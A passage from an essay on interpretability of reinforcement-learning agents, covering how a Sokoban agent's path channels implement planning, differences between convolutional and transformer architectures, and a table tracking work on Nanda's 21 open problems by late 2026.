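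Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary because 59 of the network's 96 channels directly hold the planned paths. A high value in a "push right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

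Because the plan was visible in the channels, they could read the planning method from the weights:

1. The input layers mark the first step of a path next to each box and the last step next to each target.
2. Small weight patterns, the same at every square, extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values at the end of a path. The same patterns carry these backwards and erase the path, which leaves room for an alternative.
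4. Where two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

For example, suppose a box has to make five pushes along a corridor. The network marks the first and fifth pushes, extends them to the second and fourth, and then fills in the third. It tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. Based on this account, the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

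They also argue that the path channels act as an internal value function, because positive and negative signals travel along each path and determine which one survives. If so, the learned values differ from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the channels don't record a path's length. The agent would then be a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. I think the evidence for the search is strong, but calling the channels a value function is more a matter of interpretation. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no label, though the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained separately.

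### Architecture or effort?

The Sokoban agent's architecture made it easier to interpret. The agent applies the same weights to every square, so a 3 × 3 pattern of weights can describe how a path grows anywhere on the board. A transformer computes its attention weights anew for each input to determine which positions exchange information, and in Leela another module adjusts them. This makes it much harder to read a rule from the learned weights alone. The game helped too, because Sokoban has no opponent and no element of chance, and anyone can say in advance what a plan would look like.

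The cases also differ in how much study they have received. At least four papers since 2019 have examined this family of agents, and the later ones built directly on the earlier ones' networks and probes. Leela is the only game-playing transformer with a comparable run of studies, and understanding of it has improved with each one. For instance, Cruz found heads and patterns that Jenner and colleagues had missed. Nobody has returned to MemoryDT since 2023, which may be the only reason its circuit hasn't been found.

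Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second kind of Sokoban agent, one without recurrence. That suggests recurrence isn't necessary for planning, but this network is also convolutional, so the result doesn't show whether the findings would hold for a network that uses attention instead. The direct test would be to train a transformer on the same levels with the same rewards and repeat the probing, the edits and the analysis of the weights. I suspect the probing and edits would work about as well, but that finding the rule in the weights that produces the plan would be harder in a transformer.

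### Nanda's 21 problems in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had worked directly on 11 of Nanda's 21 problems and on parts of seven more, while the other three seem untouched. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives an overview of some of the work on board games, including concept probes on open chess networks, a study of AlphaZero playing Hex, and a study of how the Go program Leela Zero reads ladders, which are long sequences of forced moves.

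| Problem | Worked on? | Closest work |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 AlphaZero methods on Leela | Yes | Concept probes on open chess networks |
| 8.2 A Go program | Yes | The ladder study |
| 8.3 A small home-made AlphaZero | Partly | AlphaZero playing Hex |
| 8.4 How Leela computes a feature | Yes | Feature tracing by Lin and colleagues |
| 8.5 An agent with a misgeneralised goal | Yes | Goal channels in a maze-solving network |
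| 8.6 Two tiny grid-world networks | No | None |
| 8.7 Predicting CoinRun's failure | Partly | The simulated CoinRun draft |
| 8.8 A decision transformer | Yes | The obstacle avoider and MemoryDT |
| 8.9 Algorithm distillation | Partly | Related agents that learn within their context |
| 8.10 A model trained on human feedback | Yes | Comparisons before and after reward training |
| 8.11 Circuits for long-term planning | Partly | Edits to a planned rhyme in Claude |
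| 8.12 The reward model | Partly | Traces of the reward in the tuned model |
| 8.13 A toy version of human-feedback training | Yes | GPT-2 trained to write negative film reviews |
| 8.14 Planning without built-in search | Yes | The Sokoban studies |
| 8.15 Policy gradients on a grid world | Yes | The rule-guesser and the Sokoban agent |
| 8.16 Policy gradients on a benchmark task | Partly | Redman's control models |
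| 8.17 Policy gradients on an Atari game | Partly | Older heat maps of what agents look at |
| 8.18 Q-learning | No | None |
| 8.19 Interpreting a copy of an agent | No | None |
| 8.20 Following an agent through training | Yes | Saved versions of the Sokoban agent and of language models |
| 8.21 Any other agent | Yes | VPT and the robot models |

"Worked on" is a low bar, and several of the judgements are debatable. For example, the maze study for 8.5 found where the network represents its goal but didn't fully explain why the goal is the wrong one. For 8.15, one could also count DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, which tested autoencoders on an agent in a toy environment.

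The community's tracker, *RL interpretability*, is little help in keeping count. It notes one piece of work in progress, an attempt from April 2023 to rebuild algorithm distillation. It lists the one-layer decision transformer as a separate problem, so its numbering is one ahead of Nanda's from 8.9 onwards.

The three untouched problems aren't the hardest on the list. Nanda rated the two problems on tiny grid-world networks B and called them a possible starting point. The closest work to problem 8.19 is MemoryDT, which learned from another agent's recorded actions instead of its logits, and Bloom didn't publish the planned comparison of the two.
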